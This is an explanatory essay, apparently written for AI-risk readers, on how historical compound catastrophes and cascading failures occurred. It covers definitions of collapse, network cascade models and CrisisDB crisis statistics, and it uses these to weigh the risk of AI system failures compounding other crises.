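# What historical compound catastrophes reveal about AI-triggered cascading failures

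## What is a compound catastrophe, and what counts as a collapse?

A compound catastrophe is a disaster caused by two or more overlapping events or pressures. Historians have proposed explanations of this kind for the end of the Bronze Age palaces of Greece, the western Roman Empire and the Classic Maya cities. Some writers on AI risk argue that AI could help bring down a society in the same way, by adding to a war, an epidemic or a financial crisis already under way, or by weakening the institutions that would otherwise have contained it. To judge this risk, we need to know how often interacting shocks have ended societies or set them back for generations, and how good the evidence is. The more often societies survive several shocks at once, the smaller the danger from a moderately harmful AI failure during other crises. Societies that survived the same troubles intact are therefore as important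 to the evidence as those that fell.

A shock is a sudden damaging event, such as an earthquake, an invasion, an epidemic or a software failure. A stress is a slow pressure that weakens a society before any shock arrives, such as rising inequality, debt or soil loss. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) similarly explain a global crisis as fast-moving triggers combining with slow-moving stresses to push a system out of its established equilibrium. On their account every crisis combines the two, so calling a crisis "compound" in this sense tells us very little. Stronger claims that a crisis is compound are more interesting, and people often confuse them with one another.

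### Contribution, overlap and cascade

A kingdom might borrow heavily for forty years, then be defeated when a neighbour invades and the unpaid garrison goes home. Debt and invasion both contribute to this defeat, but only the invasion is a shock.

An earthquake could wreck a country's northern towns in the same summer that a fever spreads through its southern ports. The two shocks would overlap, but neither would have caused the other, and perhaps neither would have made the other worse.

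In another country, a flood carries away a bridge. Grain carts cannot reach the capital, bread runs out, and a riot drives the governor from office. A single shock started this cascade, a chain in which the failure of one part or system causes the next to fail.

These claims require different evidence. Good dates are enough to show that two shocks overlapped, but showing a cascade requires evidence for each link in the chain. Saying that something contributed requires a judgement about what would have happened without it. A chronicle that records a drought, a revolt and an invasion within ten years shows only that they overlapped.

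The word "polycrisis" is subject to the same confusion. Collins Dictionary defines it as several catastrophic events happening at the same time, which requires only that they overlap. Lawrence and colleagues object that a word for any coincidence of crises would be of little use, and they dislike the phrase "perfect storm" because it implies bad luck. They reserve "polycrisis" for crises in several systems that are causally linked through shared stresses, chains of failure or feedback. In what follows, the word means crises in several systems that are causally linked and worsen one another.

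### When harms interact

Lawrence and colleagues also hold that entangled crises do harm that is "different from, and usually greater than, the sum" of what each would do separately. A little notation makes the idea exact. Write H(A) for the harm that shock A would do alone, H(B) for the harm that shock B would do alone, and H(A and B) for the harm when both strike. Two shocks interact when the joint harm differs from the sum of the separate harms, and the case that worries people is this one:

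H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

Suppose that in a province of one million people, a drought alone would kill 40,000 and a war alone would kill 60,000. If the drought strikes the eastern hills while the fighting stays on the western coast, the harms simply add, and about 100,000 people die. But suppose instead that the army seizes the grain reserves and closes the roads hungry families would have used to leave, and 180,000 people die. The interaction then accounts for 180,000 − 100,000 = 80,000 deaths, which can't be assigned to either the drought or the war because neither would have caused them alone.

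Interaction can also reduce the joint toll. If the drought withers the pasture and the invading cavalry turn back for lack of fodder, the toll might be only 70,000.

Adding the separate death tolls overstates the expected total, however, because it counts some people twice. Two unrelated epidemics that would each kill 40% of a population on their own would together kill 64% (40%, then 40% of the remaining 60%), not 80%. The correction is minor when losses are small. In the province, it would lower the total of 100,000 by 2,400. For very deadly shocks, the simple sum is too high a baseline, and using it could hide a real interaction.

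A more serious difficulty is that whether shocks interact can depend on what H measures. Suppose the provincial government falls once deaths pass 90,000. Neither the drought nor the war alone brings it down, but together they do, even in the version where the deaths merely add. In that version, there is no interaction if H counts deaths, but there is if H counts fallen governments, because each shock alone topples none and the two together topple one. Two historians who agree on every fact about this province could therefore disagree about whether its shocks interacted, because they chose different measures for H.

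History also supplies only one of the three numbers, H(A and B), which is more or less on record because the drought and the war both happened. Neither happened alone, so researchers have to estimate H(A) and H(B) from other places that had only the drought or only the war.

### Rival definitions of collapse

Most of the cases that matter here ended in collapse, meaning a rapid, lasting loss of political organisation and social complexity, often with population loss. This is close to the standard definition, which comes from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter. *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1988) defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity means the number of distinct parts and roles in a society, its layers of rank and its degree of central control. "Established" means that the society had been at that level,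 or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. "Rapid" means within a few decades. Tainter classes slower or milder losses as weakness or decline.

These conditions exclude the Carolingian Empire, which Charlemagne built and his grandsons divided. Tainter regards it as a failed attempt at empire building. He also excludes the Byzantine and Ottoman empires. But he includes quite small societies, since villagers who give up settled life for foraging have lost an established level of complexity, just as Rome did.

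The archaeologist Colin Renfrew wrote a longer description in 1979, which Ross (1993) reprints in full in *Look upon my works, ye mighty, and despair*. Its main headings are the collapse of central administration, the disappearance of the traditional elite, the collapse of the centralised economy, and the abandonment of settlements along with population decline. Renfrew allowed around 100 years for the process, so a breakdown that took eighty years would fit his description but not Tainter's. Ross argues that the list does not even fit the fall of the western Roman Empire, the case most people have in mind when they speak of collapse.

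Renfrew's list of the features of a collapse includes the absence of a single, obvious cause. That item deserves particular suspicion in a study of compound catastrophe, because if researchers use the list to choose their cases, a finding that collapses have many causes will partly reflect how they chose them.

Other definitions emphasize people more than politics. *Introducing Collapse*, the first chapter of Guy Middleton's book *Understanding Collapse*, contrasts Tainter with the geographer Jared Diamond, who defined collapse as a drastic decrease in population "and/or" complexity, so a large enough loss of people qualifies by itself. University College Cork's *What is societal collapse* instead proposes defining collapse as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people, and cites the scarcity caused by almost a decade of conflict in Yemen. By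 this definition, the fall of a government that did not help meet those needs might not count as a collapse.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different endings as one. A regime ends when one set of rulers replaces another and the state carries on. A state ends when the political unit breaks up or disappears. A population ends, or nearly so, when most of its people die or leave. Middleton (2012), in *Nothing Lasts Forever*, points out that a change of dynasty in China or Egypt might be either a new regime or the destruction of one state and the founding of another, and that the word "dynasty" doesn't distinguish the two. He also reports the archaeologist George Cowgill's objection that an empire can fragment while the societies inside it lose none of their complexity.

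China's Western Zhou dynasty shows that one of these endings can happen without the others. In 771 BC northern invaders killed its last king and sacked the capital. The court moved east and kept the dynastic name for another five centuries, though its kings were figureheads and regional states fought each other for supremacy. Tainter counts this as a collapse. Yet Confucius and the classical schools of Chinese philosophy emerged during the centuries of disorder that followed, and Middleton cites one historian's view that 771 would have seemed little different from the years on either side of it.

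Depopulation is hard to interpret. The inhabitants of an abandoned town may have died or moved away. *Introducing Collapse* gives the modern example of Detroit, which lost more than a quarter of its people in a decade, largely because they moved elsewhere. The same chapter notes that medieval European states survived the enormous mortality of the Black Death, while the two Norse settlements in Greenland, which Diamond treats as a collapse, seem to have been abandoned in a fairly orderly way.

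The choice of definition changes the count, as five well-known episodes show:

| Episode | Did a state break up? | Rapid loss of established complexity? | Great loss of people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Zhou, 771 BC | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Western Roman Empire, fifth century AD | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Carolingian Empire, ninth century | Yes | No, too short-lived | None known |
| Norse Greenland, fifteenth century | No state to break up | No | Yes |
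| Western Europe after the Black Death | No | No | Yes |

Three of the five cases count as collapses if the end of a state is enough, and two do if Tainter's conditions apply. If the test is population loss, two or three count, but these include Greenland and plague-stricken Europe and exclude the Zhou. The percentage of past crises that ended in collapse therefore depends on which definition is used.

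A long setback is a loss of population, output or organisation that takes generations to reverse but falls short of full collapse. Europe after the Black Death is the clearest example. Its kingdoms went on taxing and fighting, but much of the continent needed more than a century to regain its population. A long setback is defined by how slowly the losses are recovered, whereas a collapse is defined by how quickly and how far organisation falls. Egypt's Old Kingdom therefore counts as a collapse even though, by Tainter's dates, order began to return just fifty years after it fell in 2181 BC, with full central control taking much longer. A long setback may be the more relevant outcome for AI risk, since a modern state could keep its government and borders through a disaster and still be poorer for two generations.

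### Counting causes

Finally, the phrase "many causes" is ambiguous because the number of causes depends on how they are grouped. Tainter sorted earlier theories of collapse into eleven themes, among them resource depletion, catastrophes, intruders, class conflict and a chance run of events. He warned that the themes overlap and that some could be divided further. Resource depletion, for instance, covers both farmers slowly exhausting their soil and a sudden change of climate. If a historian blames both for the same collapse, Tainter's headings would group them as one cause, while almost anyone else would count two.

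Likewise, the number of causes we count for a single famine depends on how finely we describe it. We could list one cause (drought) or three (failed rains, empty granaries and closed roads), and asking why the granaries were empty could easily bring the count to six.

Long lists of causes can also include effects. Resilience's essay *The Fall of the Mediterranean society during the Bronze age* compares such lists to a flu patient complaining of several "stressors", namely fever, sneezing, a sore throat and aching joints. The comparison is a fair warning about lists but a much weaker argument that collapses have a single cause, because a doctor can test for the flu virus and nobody has an equivalent test for a fallen kingdom. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, draws the more useful lesson that naming contributing factors explains little until someone shows how they are connected.

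The terms "single cause" and "many causes" are meaningful only if we say how we are counting. One workable rule is to count shocks by origin, so that two events are separate shocks if neither caused the other and no common event caused both. In March 2011 an earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami, which flooded the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. This was one shock and a cascade if we count by origin, but three disasters if we count by type, and most people call it a triple disaster. Either count is legitimate as long as an argument keeps to one of them. If a faulty AI system halted hospitals, ports and banks on one morning, that would be one shock by origin and three failures by system. The history of societies struck by three unrelated shocks would be a poor guide to it.

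## How does one shock make another worse?

When an army seizes the grain that a drought-stricken province needs, it is clear why the war and the drought kill more people together than they would have separately. In most crises the link is harder to find, and without one there is little evidence beyond timing that two shocks interacted. Researchers have proposed four main kinds of link. One stress can weaken several systems at once, one failure can set off another, two failing systems can keep worsening each other, and a first shock can use up the reserves a society needs to survive a second. Lawrence and colleagues borrowed much of this list from ecologists, who had compared thirty kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems.

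### Shared stresses and domino effects

Lawrence and colleagues compare a system to a ball in a bowl. Stresses slowly make the bowl shallower, until a shock that would once have only rocked the ball knocks it out. Some stresses do this to several systems at once. An ageing population, for example, sends more patients to hospital and leaves fewer workers to pay for their care, so an epidemic would strike when both the hospitals and the treasury were already weak. Two systems under the same stress may also fail in the same decade without either causing the other, and we can't tell this from a cascade by the dates alone.

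*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) proposes that a system gives way when stress exceeds its capacity to cope. Applying this rule requires measuring stress and capacity separately. That is difficult for past societies, because historians often infer that a state had little capacity from the fact that it fell.

They also distinguish stresses that multiply from stresses that add. Stresses multiply when each is necessary, as an insect-borne disease needs both the germ and the insect. Stresses add when any one could be enough by itself if it were large enough. In practice, thresholds blur the distinction. For example, the imaginary provincial government fell even when the deaths only added.

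A domino effect is a cascade that crosses from one system to another. Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggest that this happened in 2008, when oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 by mid-year. American petrol passed $4 a gallon in early June. Many households in the outer suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida had shaky finances and commutes of two hours or more, and the higher petrol price made their homes harder to afford. Mortgage defaults soared, and securities backed by the mortgages lost value. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, banks could no longer tell which of their partners were solvent, so they stopped doing business with one another.

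The evidence for the last links in this chain is much stronger than the evidence for the first. To support the role of petrol, Homer-Dixon and colleagues cite a finding that house prices in five American cities fell most where commutes were longest. But those figures are for 2007, before petrol reached $4, and the housing bubble had also been largest in the outer suburbs. Prices there might have fallen furthest even if petrol had been cheap. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what triggered the crisis.

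### Feedback between systems

A domino effect ends when the last failure in the chain has happened, but feedback can go on doing damage with no further push from outside. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025) calls feedback destabilising if it amplifies a change and stabilising if it dampens the change. An epidemic that fills the hospitals is a domino effect. If the overwhelmed hospitals then treat patients badly and spread the infection, the epidemic grows and sends them more patients, which is destabilising feedback.

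Suppose each unit of damage causes r units of new damage in the next round of the loop. If r is below one, the total comes to 1/(1 − r) times the original damage, so a loop with r = 0.5 doubles the harm and a loop with r = 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If r is one or more, the damage keeps mounting until something outside the loop stops it. Slightly weakening hospitals or banks can raise r, which adds little harm when r is low but a great deal when r is already close to one.

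The same system can also switch from dampening a shock to amplifying it. High oil prices normally lead producers to sell more and consumers to use less, which brings prices back down. According to Homer-Dixon and colleagues, rising prices in the first half of 2008 instead attracted speculators, who drove prices higher. Similarly, as grain prices climbed, Brazil, India, Vietnam and other producers banned exports to protect their own people, which raised prices for everyone else.

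### Exhausted reserves

Those bans hurt as much as they did partly because world grain stocks carried over from 2007 were low. With so little in reserve, an Australian drought and other fairly ordinary shocks moved prices a lot. Many governments had run down their national stores because they assumed that efficient world markets made a large food crisis unlikely.

A state's other reserves can run out in the same way. It has limited money, soldiers and competent officials, and those it commits to one disaster are not available for another. A second disaster can therefore do more damage if it arrives before the state has recovered, even if the two are unrelated.

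We can estimate how often that will happen. Suppose that shocks arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, and that recovery from each takes τ years. The chance that no new shock arrives during a recovery is exp(−λτ), so the chance that at least one does is

1 − exp(−λτ)

With one shock a decade on average (λ = 0.1) and a two-year recovery (τ = 2), the chance of overlap is about 18%. It rises to 33% if recovery takes four years and 63% if it takes ten. The chance depends only on the product of λ and τ, so an AI failure that doubled recovery times would raise it as much as one that doubled the number of shocks.

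Overlapping shocks are therefore common. At the original rates, a state that lasted three centuries would suffer about thirty shocks, and in five or so cases another would arrive before it had recovered. Roughly once in six centuries, two more shocks would follow within two years of the first. Two disasters in quick succession do not distinguish a fallen state, because most long-lived states also suffered them.

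This is only a baseline, because real shocks often affect each other's timing. Buma (2015), in *Disturbance interactions*, notes that one disturbance in an ecosystem can change the likelihood of the next or reduce the ecosystem's ability to recover from it. If a first shock doubled both λ and τ, the 18% would become 55%. The formula also counts overlaps without measuring harm, and a second shock that arrives during recovery may do no more damage than it would have at any other time.

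### Why coupled networks fail abruptly

Two systems that depend on each other can fail much more suddenly than either would alone. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents the best-known model of this and illustrates it with the power and internet networks involved in Italy's 2003 blackout.

The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. The nodes in A might be power stations, and those in B the computers that control them. Random links connect the nodes within each network. Each node in A is also paired with one node in B, and if either fails, so does the other. A node works only while it is connected to the main body of its own network, called the core.

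The cascade begins when some nodes in A fail at random:

1. Their partners in B fail too.
2. The losses break A into pieces, and every node cut off from A's core stops working.
3. The partners of those nodes fail, which breaks up B and cuts off more of its nodes.
4. Those nodes bring down their partners in A, and the process repeats until no more nodes are cut off.

If each node has four links on average, the equations give these results for very large networks:

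| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, each of two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually and keeps some kind of core until 75% of its nodes have gone. The coupled pair holds up fairly well with 38% gone but disappears at 40%. Buldyrev and colleagues find that, in general, the pair survives only if the share of nodes left after the initial damage is at least 2.4554/k, where k is the average number of links per node. At that threshold, the working share drops from 1.2564/k straight to zero. Their 2009 preprint implies that the threshold for a single network is 1/k.

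The reason for the sudden drop lies in a single exponent. Let p be the share of nodes left after the initial damage and s the share still working at the end. Then

one network: s = p(1 − exp(−ks))

two coupled networks: s = p(1 − exp(−ks))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the core. In the coupled pair, both the node and its partner need such a link, so the chance is squared. When s is small, the bracket is roughly ks, so a small core in a single network can sustain itself if pk is greater than one. In the coupled pair, the right-hand side is roughly pk²s², which is far less than s when s is small. A small core therefore cannot sustain itself, and the pair ends up with either a large core or none.

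The cascade can also slow down and then speed up again. With four links per node and 40% of nodes gone at the start, the core falls to 53% of the original nodes in the first round, then to 43%, 39% and 36%. In the eighth round the pair loses only about 1.4% of its nodes, and 30% still work. The losses then speed up, and no working nodes remain after the fifteenth round.

Real systems differ from this model in ways that mostly make it too pessimistic. Its nodes have no backup supplies, nobody repairs anything, and every node depends completely on a partner chosen without regard to distance. *Cascading failures in interdependent lattice networks*, by Li, Bashan and colleagues, placed both networks on the same map and limited how far away a partner could be. The networks failed gradually when partners were within about eight grid squares of each other. Abrupt failure returned when partners could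 be farther apart. A kingdom whose villages relied mainly on their neighbours would probably have failed gradually, but no one has measured the equivalent of k or p for a past society. The model shows that mutual dependence can turn survivable damage into total failure, but it isn't evidence that any particular state fell this way.

### Two theories of growing fragility

According to two influential theories, a society that had survived droughts and invasions for centuries might collapse after one more because it had been growing more fragile all along.

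In Tainter's theory, societies deal with problems by adding officials, specialists, rules and layers of command, which all use energy in the form of food, labour or money. The best solutions tend to come first, so each addition brings a smaller benefit than the last. Suppose that ten tax collectors bring in 100 tonnes of grain, and an eleventh adds two tonnes but eats three. The average collector still brings in more than nine tonnes, so the service looks healthy even though adding the eleventh made the state poorer. A society that keeps expanding in this way has less and less to spare, until it cannot absorb a shock it would once have survived.

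In *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024) simulated a society of 400 nodes. Random shocks cut its energy supply, and whenever energy per head fell below a minimum, the society turned one worker into an administrator, who produced nothing but made connected workers more productive. Early appointments helped, but later ones reduced production more than they raised it. This led to further shortages and further appointments, and the society collapsed when only administrators remained. The collapse depended heavily on a rule that administrators could never go back to work. When the researchers let people change roles at random, the society could escape collapse.

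The main objection to Tainter's theory is that hardly anyone has measured the returns he describes, and without such measurements the theory can explain almost any collapse after the event. Schunck and colleagues concede that evidence on how societies' complexity changes over time is scarce. The modern evidence is indirect. Tainter and colleagues studied three million patents and found that research teams had grown since the mid-1970s while patents per inventor had fallen, according to Utah State University. That suggests diminishing returns in one kind of research, but it doesn't show that the last officials Rome added cost more than they were worth.

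Structural-demographic theory gives more attention to conflict. The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed it to explain state breakdown in early modern England, France, Turkey and China, and Peter Turchin later expressed it in mathematical models. As population grows, labour becomes plentiful, wages fall and landowners prosper. More families then become rich enough to compete for a limited number of high offices. The losers can recruit angry and impoverished followers, just as the government is running out of money. These pressures build over decades, but the event that triggers the breakdown is much less predictable.

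In *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China*, researchers combine the pressures into a Political Stress Index:

political stress = popular impoverishment × elite competition × state insolvency

The index multiplies three pressures, so it rises eightfold if all three double and stays low if any one is close to zero, however bad the others become. Because the formula assumes that the pressures interact, a rise in the index is not evidence that they do.

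In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, the theory's supporters count detailed studies of at least twenty crises and judge that the data support its predictions well. The main objection is that studying crises cannot show how often the same pressures built up and no crisis followed. CrisisDB answers only part of this objection because, although it records mild outcomes as well as terrible ones, it too consists of crises. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) maps 127 works in the wider field of mathematical history and finds that researchers apply the theory much more readily than they test it.

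The theory also seems to fit modern economies poorly. Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, tested it on the United States. Labour supply explained only about 11% of the variation in wages between 1980 and 2016, while automation explained 63%. Elite incomes kept rising, whereas the theory predicts that they rise and then fall. She accepts that the theory has support for pre-industrial societies, and her results still allow for inequality as a source of political stress. But they undermine the theory's explanation of that inequality, and therefore any forecast for a modern state that relies on labour supply.

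### When one shock relieves another

Shocks can also make each other milder. The financial crash of 2008 reduced demand so sharply that the price of oil fell by nearly $100 a barrel in three months, ending the price shock that may have helped cause the crash. If structural-demographic theory is right, an epidemic that kills many labourers should raise the survivors' wages and so ease one of the pressures on the state. Links between societies can also help, because the roads and markets that spread a crisis also carry food, money and skilled people to repair the damage.

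Crises can also prompt reform. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge the objection that past societies often innovated and reorganised in response to trouble, and ended up better off. They reply that societies have often missed such chances or made the wrong changes, but they don't count how often reform succeeded or failed. They also argue that earlier crises usually left other regions unharmed and able to help with rebuilding, whereas a crisis in today's tightly connected world could leave few outsiders able to help. If so, past recoveries may make us too optimistic about recovering from a global disaster, though not necessarily from a local one.

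The response to the food crisis brought some relief, but it was limited. High prices encouraged farmers in the main wheat- and maize-exporting countries to grow 25% to 30% more the following year, and China and India sharply increased public spending on agriculture. In August 2010, Russia banned grain exports after a severe drought. By the following spring, world food prices averaged 20% above their 2008 level.

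## How often have past crises ended in collapse?

The most systematic count so far suggests that about one past crisis in twenty ended in some kind of collapse, while about half involved a civil war. It comes from CrisisDB, a database of 168 crises compiled by researchers at Seshat, a project that gathers information about past societies. We can't use these figures to judge how dangerous it is for shocks to coincide, because CrisisDB doesn't record which shocks came before each crisis. The one-in-twenty figure also seems to measure something other than the fall of states.

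### Choosing the crises

*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) uses CrisisDB to look beyond the few famous cases, such as the fall of Rome, that earlier studies tended to return to. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) summarises a preprint of the study. Hoyer and colleagues define a crisis as "a period of high societal stress and risk of systemic dysfunction", when unrest, failing institutions or political instability seem worse than in the previous fifty years or so. The definition doesn't require a bad ending, so it includes the Meiji Restoration, from which Japan emerged with a stronger state, as well as the French Revolution.

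The researchers asked historians for suggestions and searched the literature, looking for near misses as well as disasters. They found 250 cases and dropped 82 because there was too little information about them. The remaining 168 date from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century, with more from recent centuries, and involve societies ranging from city-states to empires.

This selection could bias the share of collapses in either direction. Mild crises are less likely to appear in chronicles, so the sample probably has too few of them, which would make collapse look more common than it was. But a society that disappeared completely may have left too little evidence to qualify. If one in five of the 82 discarded cases had ended in collapse, the share across all 250 would be nearly 10%.

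### What the researchers recorded

These figures come from Seshat's *Crisis Consequences* table, which lists fifteen possible consequences for each crisis. They include population decline, epidemic, uprising, civil war, fragmentation, loss of the capital, foreign conquest and the assassination of a ruler. Six more columns cover reforms, such as a wider right to vote. Researchers mark each item as present, absent or unknown, with extra codes for inferences and disputes.

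According to FJehn, the median crisis lasted 22 years, but crises ranged from less than a year to more than two centuries. One of the longest was Rome's Conflict of the Orders, in which commoners slowly won political rights from the aristocracy between 494 and 287 BC. Worse crises did not lead to more reform, but reforms followed 65% of the crises that included a revolution and only 23% of the others. Crises were no milder in 1850 than in 1000 BC. FJehn considers this finding fairly robust because probably only the worst early crises left records, which should make the distant past look more violent than it was.

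Hoyer, Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no typical crisis. Their main finding is that the consequences of crises are uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable. Knowing that a crisis included an epidemic, for instance, would help little in guessing whether it also included a civil war.

This is some evidence against a standard cascade. If epidemics regularly led to revolts, and revolts to conquest, all three should tend to appear together. But a database made up only of crises can hide such links. Suppose that, out of 1,000 generations, 100 have an epidemic, 100 have an uprising and 20 have both, which is twice as many as chance would produce. A database of only the 180 generations with at least one of the two would show uprisings in 20% of the generations with an epidemic and in all 80 of those without one. Epidemics would seem to prevent uprisings, even though the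 two tend to occur together. CrisisDB has a looser entry rule, so the distortion should be smaller, but it could still hide some real interactions.

### What the 5% counts

Seshat's home page labels the collapse column "Population Collapse", and the individual records fit that narrower meaning. Researchers marked population collapse absent for the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom, which Tainter counts as a collapse, and for the fall of China's Qin dynasty, when rebels destroyed the capital and killed the last ruler. But they marked it present for a crisis in Peru's Wari Empire around 650, although the empire lasted for more than three centuries afterwards.

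The 5% therefore seems to be the share of crises in which the population collapsed. No column closely matches state collapse. Of the first twenty-five records in the table, twelve include fragmentation or foreign conquest, but one of these is the American Civil War, which the United States survived.

Even the population collapses are uncertain. Six of those twenty-five records include one, all in the Americas: Cahokia, Tiwanaku, the Hohokam, the Classic Maya, Wari and the Illinois Confederation. For several of them, archaeologists work from abandoned sites, whose inhabitants may have moved. According to the entry for Tiwanaku, in Bolivia, people left for better farmland and did not die out.

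Five per cent of 168 is about eight cases. If we treat the 168 as a random sample of past crises, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is roughly 2% to 9%. Eight collapses are far too few for comparing compound crises with those that had a single shock. Suppose that each kind made up half of the sample and that seven of the eight collapses followed compound crises. If the two kinds were equally likely to end in collapse, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. Only a split of eight to zero would meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

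CrisisDB can't be used for this comparison, because its table has no column for earlier shocks and treats an epidemic as a consequence. A plague that started a crisis is therefore recorded the same way as one that armies spread during it. The Eastern Roman crisis of 540 to 554, for example, has the plague of Justinian in its title and "epidemic" among its consequences.

Seshat's technical documentation describes separate tables for droughts, famines, crop failures, locusts and disease outbreaks, but none of these tables has a field that identifies a crisis. Matching their entries to crises by place and date could reveal overlaps, but not causes or interactions. The written descriptions of crises often discuss causes. The one for the Chinese Revolution of 1911, for example, lists earlier rebellions, droughts, strained public finances and conflict with foreign powers, but no coded column records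 any of these as a cause.

We therefore cannot use CrisisDB to work out how often collapses had compound causes, or how often several shocks together led to collapse. *The Spectrum of (Poly)Crisis*, a study by Samantha Holder and colleagues from the same project, surveys only three historical periods, which is too few to work out either frequency.

### Severe crises are common

The project's own researchers sometimes make the record sound much bleaker than the 5% figure does. In the policy brief *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) write that the "vast majority" of cases ended in massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or even complete collapse. Both claims can be true because collapse is only one of the outcomes listed, and civil war alone accounts for about half of the cases. Most crises were terrible for the people who lived through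 them, but few ended in population collapse.

The brief measures severity by adding up how many of the fifteen consequences occurred. This gives an assassination the same weight as the loss of most of the population, and it gives no weight to anything unknown. Five records show the effect, counting inferred consequences as present:

| Crisis | Present, out of 15 | Unknown | Population collapse? |
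|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment of Cahokia, 1200–1250 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Hohokam collapse, 1350–1450 | 3 | 11 | Yes |
| Classic Maya collapse, 800–900 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| End of Egypt's Old Kingdom, c. 2150 BC | 6 | 2 | No |
| Fall of the Qin dynasty, 210–207 BC | 9 | 0 | No |

The fall of the Qin scores more than four times as high as the abandonment of Cahokia, a large settlement near modern St Louis. Yet China soon had another imperial dynasty, whereas people did not use Cahokia again until the eighteenth century. Chinese historians described the Qin dynasty's last years in detail, but Cahokia left no written records. Scores can therefore depend on how well a crisis was documented, so even a catastrophe can score low.

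A 5% risk is also less reassuring when crises recur. A society with a 5% chance of collapse in each of ten crises would have about a 40% chance of collapsing in at least one of them.

### Crises that stayed mild

Hoyer et al. (2025) examined four cases in which a society seemed headed for serious violence but largely avoided it. The policy brief describes two of them, the United States in the Progressive Era and Britain during Chartism, a mass movement for working men's right to vote.

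In the United States, labourers' wages had fallen behind economic growth while the number of millionaires soared, and the government sent troops against strikers in Colorado and elsewhere. In the early 1900s, President Theodore Roosevelt and rich industrialists, including J.P. Morgan and John Rockefeller, began to support safety rules, wage guarantees and collective bargaining. Britain had similar poverty in its industrial cities and a rapidly growing public debt. It extended the vote in stages, protected workers and expanded its tax system and bureaucracy, and its debt then stabilised. Hoyer and colleagues attribute these outcomes to reduced inequality, stronger states and elites willing to give up some of their privileges.

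How Britain's government appears depends a good deal on the dates chosen. The policy brief starts the Chartist period in 1819 and credits it with extensions of the vote as late as 1928, which makes the government look like a reformer. The CrisisDB record covers only 1830 to 1848, and its description ends with the movement in decline and its demands unmet. During the last decade of that shorter period, the government spent much of its effort arresting Chartists.

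The researchers also chose all four cases because they turned out well. To learn whether reform was the reason, we would need to know how often elites made similar concessions and civil war broke out anyway. The American and British governments were dealing mainly with slow stresses, so neither example shows that reform can save a state from an invasion, a famine and an epidemic at once.

For contrast, the brief describes fourteenth-century Egypt, where floods ruined the food supply and plague killed much of the population. The Mamluk rulers spent heavily on monuments instead of relief, and then came civil war and the assassination of a sultan. The brief says the Mamluk state collapsed "not long after", but the Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, about 170 years after the Black Death arrived. Egypt is therefore better evidence that a badly governed state can survive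 several shocks for a long time.

### The same shocks with different results

The best evidence in this research on surviving several shocks comes from individual states. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett et al., 2023) describes the Ottoman Empire's crisis in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. A drought in the 1590s was the longest in the eastern Mediterranean for six centuries. Harvests failed, disease spread, and local elites led rebellions in Anatolia while the empire was also fighting foreign wars. Famine, violence, flight and infection made one another worse, and parts of the empire lost at least half their people. This was a polycrisis in the strict sense, and by many definitions those regions suffered a long setback, but the Ottoman state lasted until 1922.

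Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues think that irrigation works, drinking water supplies and systems for sharing food with the needy helped to save it, and that the deaths themselves relieved the pressure on land and food. They also argue that the state had kept much of its capacity, but part of their evidence is that it put down the rebellions, which comes close to inferring its strength from its survival.

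Their comparison of two periods of Qing China avoids some of this difficulty. In the first half of the dynasty, which took power in 1644, droughts and famines caused little political trouble, partly because the state distributed grain from public stores. In the nineteenth century, similar natural shocks coincided with a sharp rise in unrest. By then farmland was scarce, corruption had weakened the granaries, and many educated men could not get government posts. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, often described as the bloodiest civil war in history, was led by a man who had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations. The contrast suggests that the state's condition mattered, though foreign powers such as Britain had also become a much greater threat by the nineteenth century.

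The history of England and France suggests that climate alone does not explain political turmoil. Both countries suffered cold weather, poor harvests, epidemics and political turmoil in the 1640s and 1650s. But between 1789 and 1870, when the climate was somewhat better, France had a series of revolutions and England had none.

Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues also list states that survived severe adversity. The Byzantine Empire withstood decades of famine, plague and other pressures. Mughal India, Ptolemaic Egypt and Japan's Ashikaga shogunate survived serious droughts, and the shogunate was comparable in size to the Classic Maya states. These examples show that such shocks need not be fatal, but we cannot calculate a survival rate from a list of survivors.

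Other states, including Tang China in the tenth century and Romanov Russia in 1917, fell without any obvious environmental shock. They are good evidence that climate doesn't explain every collapse, although historians disagree about how much cooling after volcanic eruptions contributed to the falls of Chinese dynasties. But these collapses still resulted from several shocks at once. In 1917, Russia was losing a world war, its cities were short of food, and its army was mutinying.

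### Old age or bad luck?

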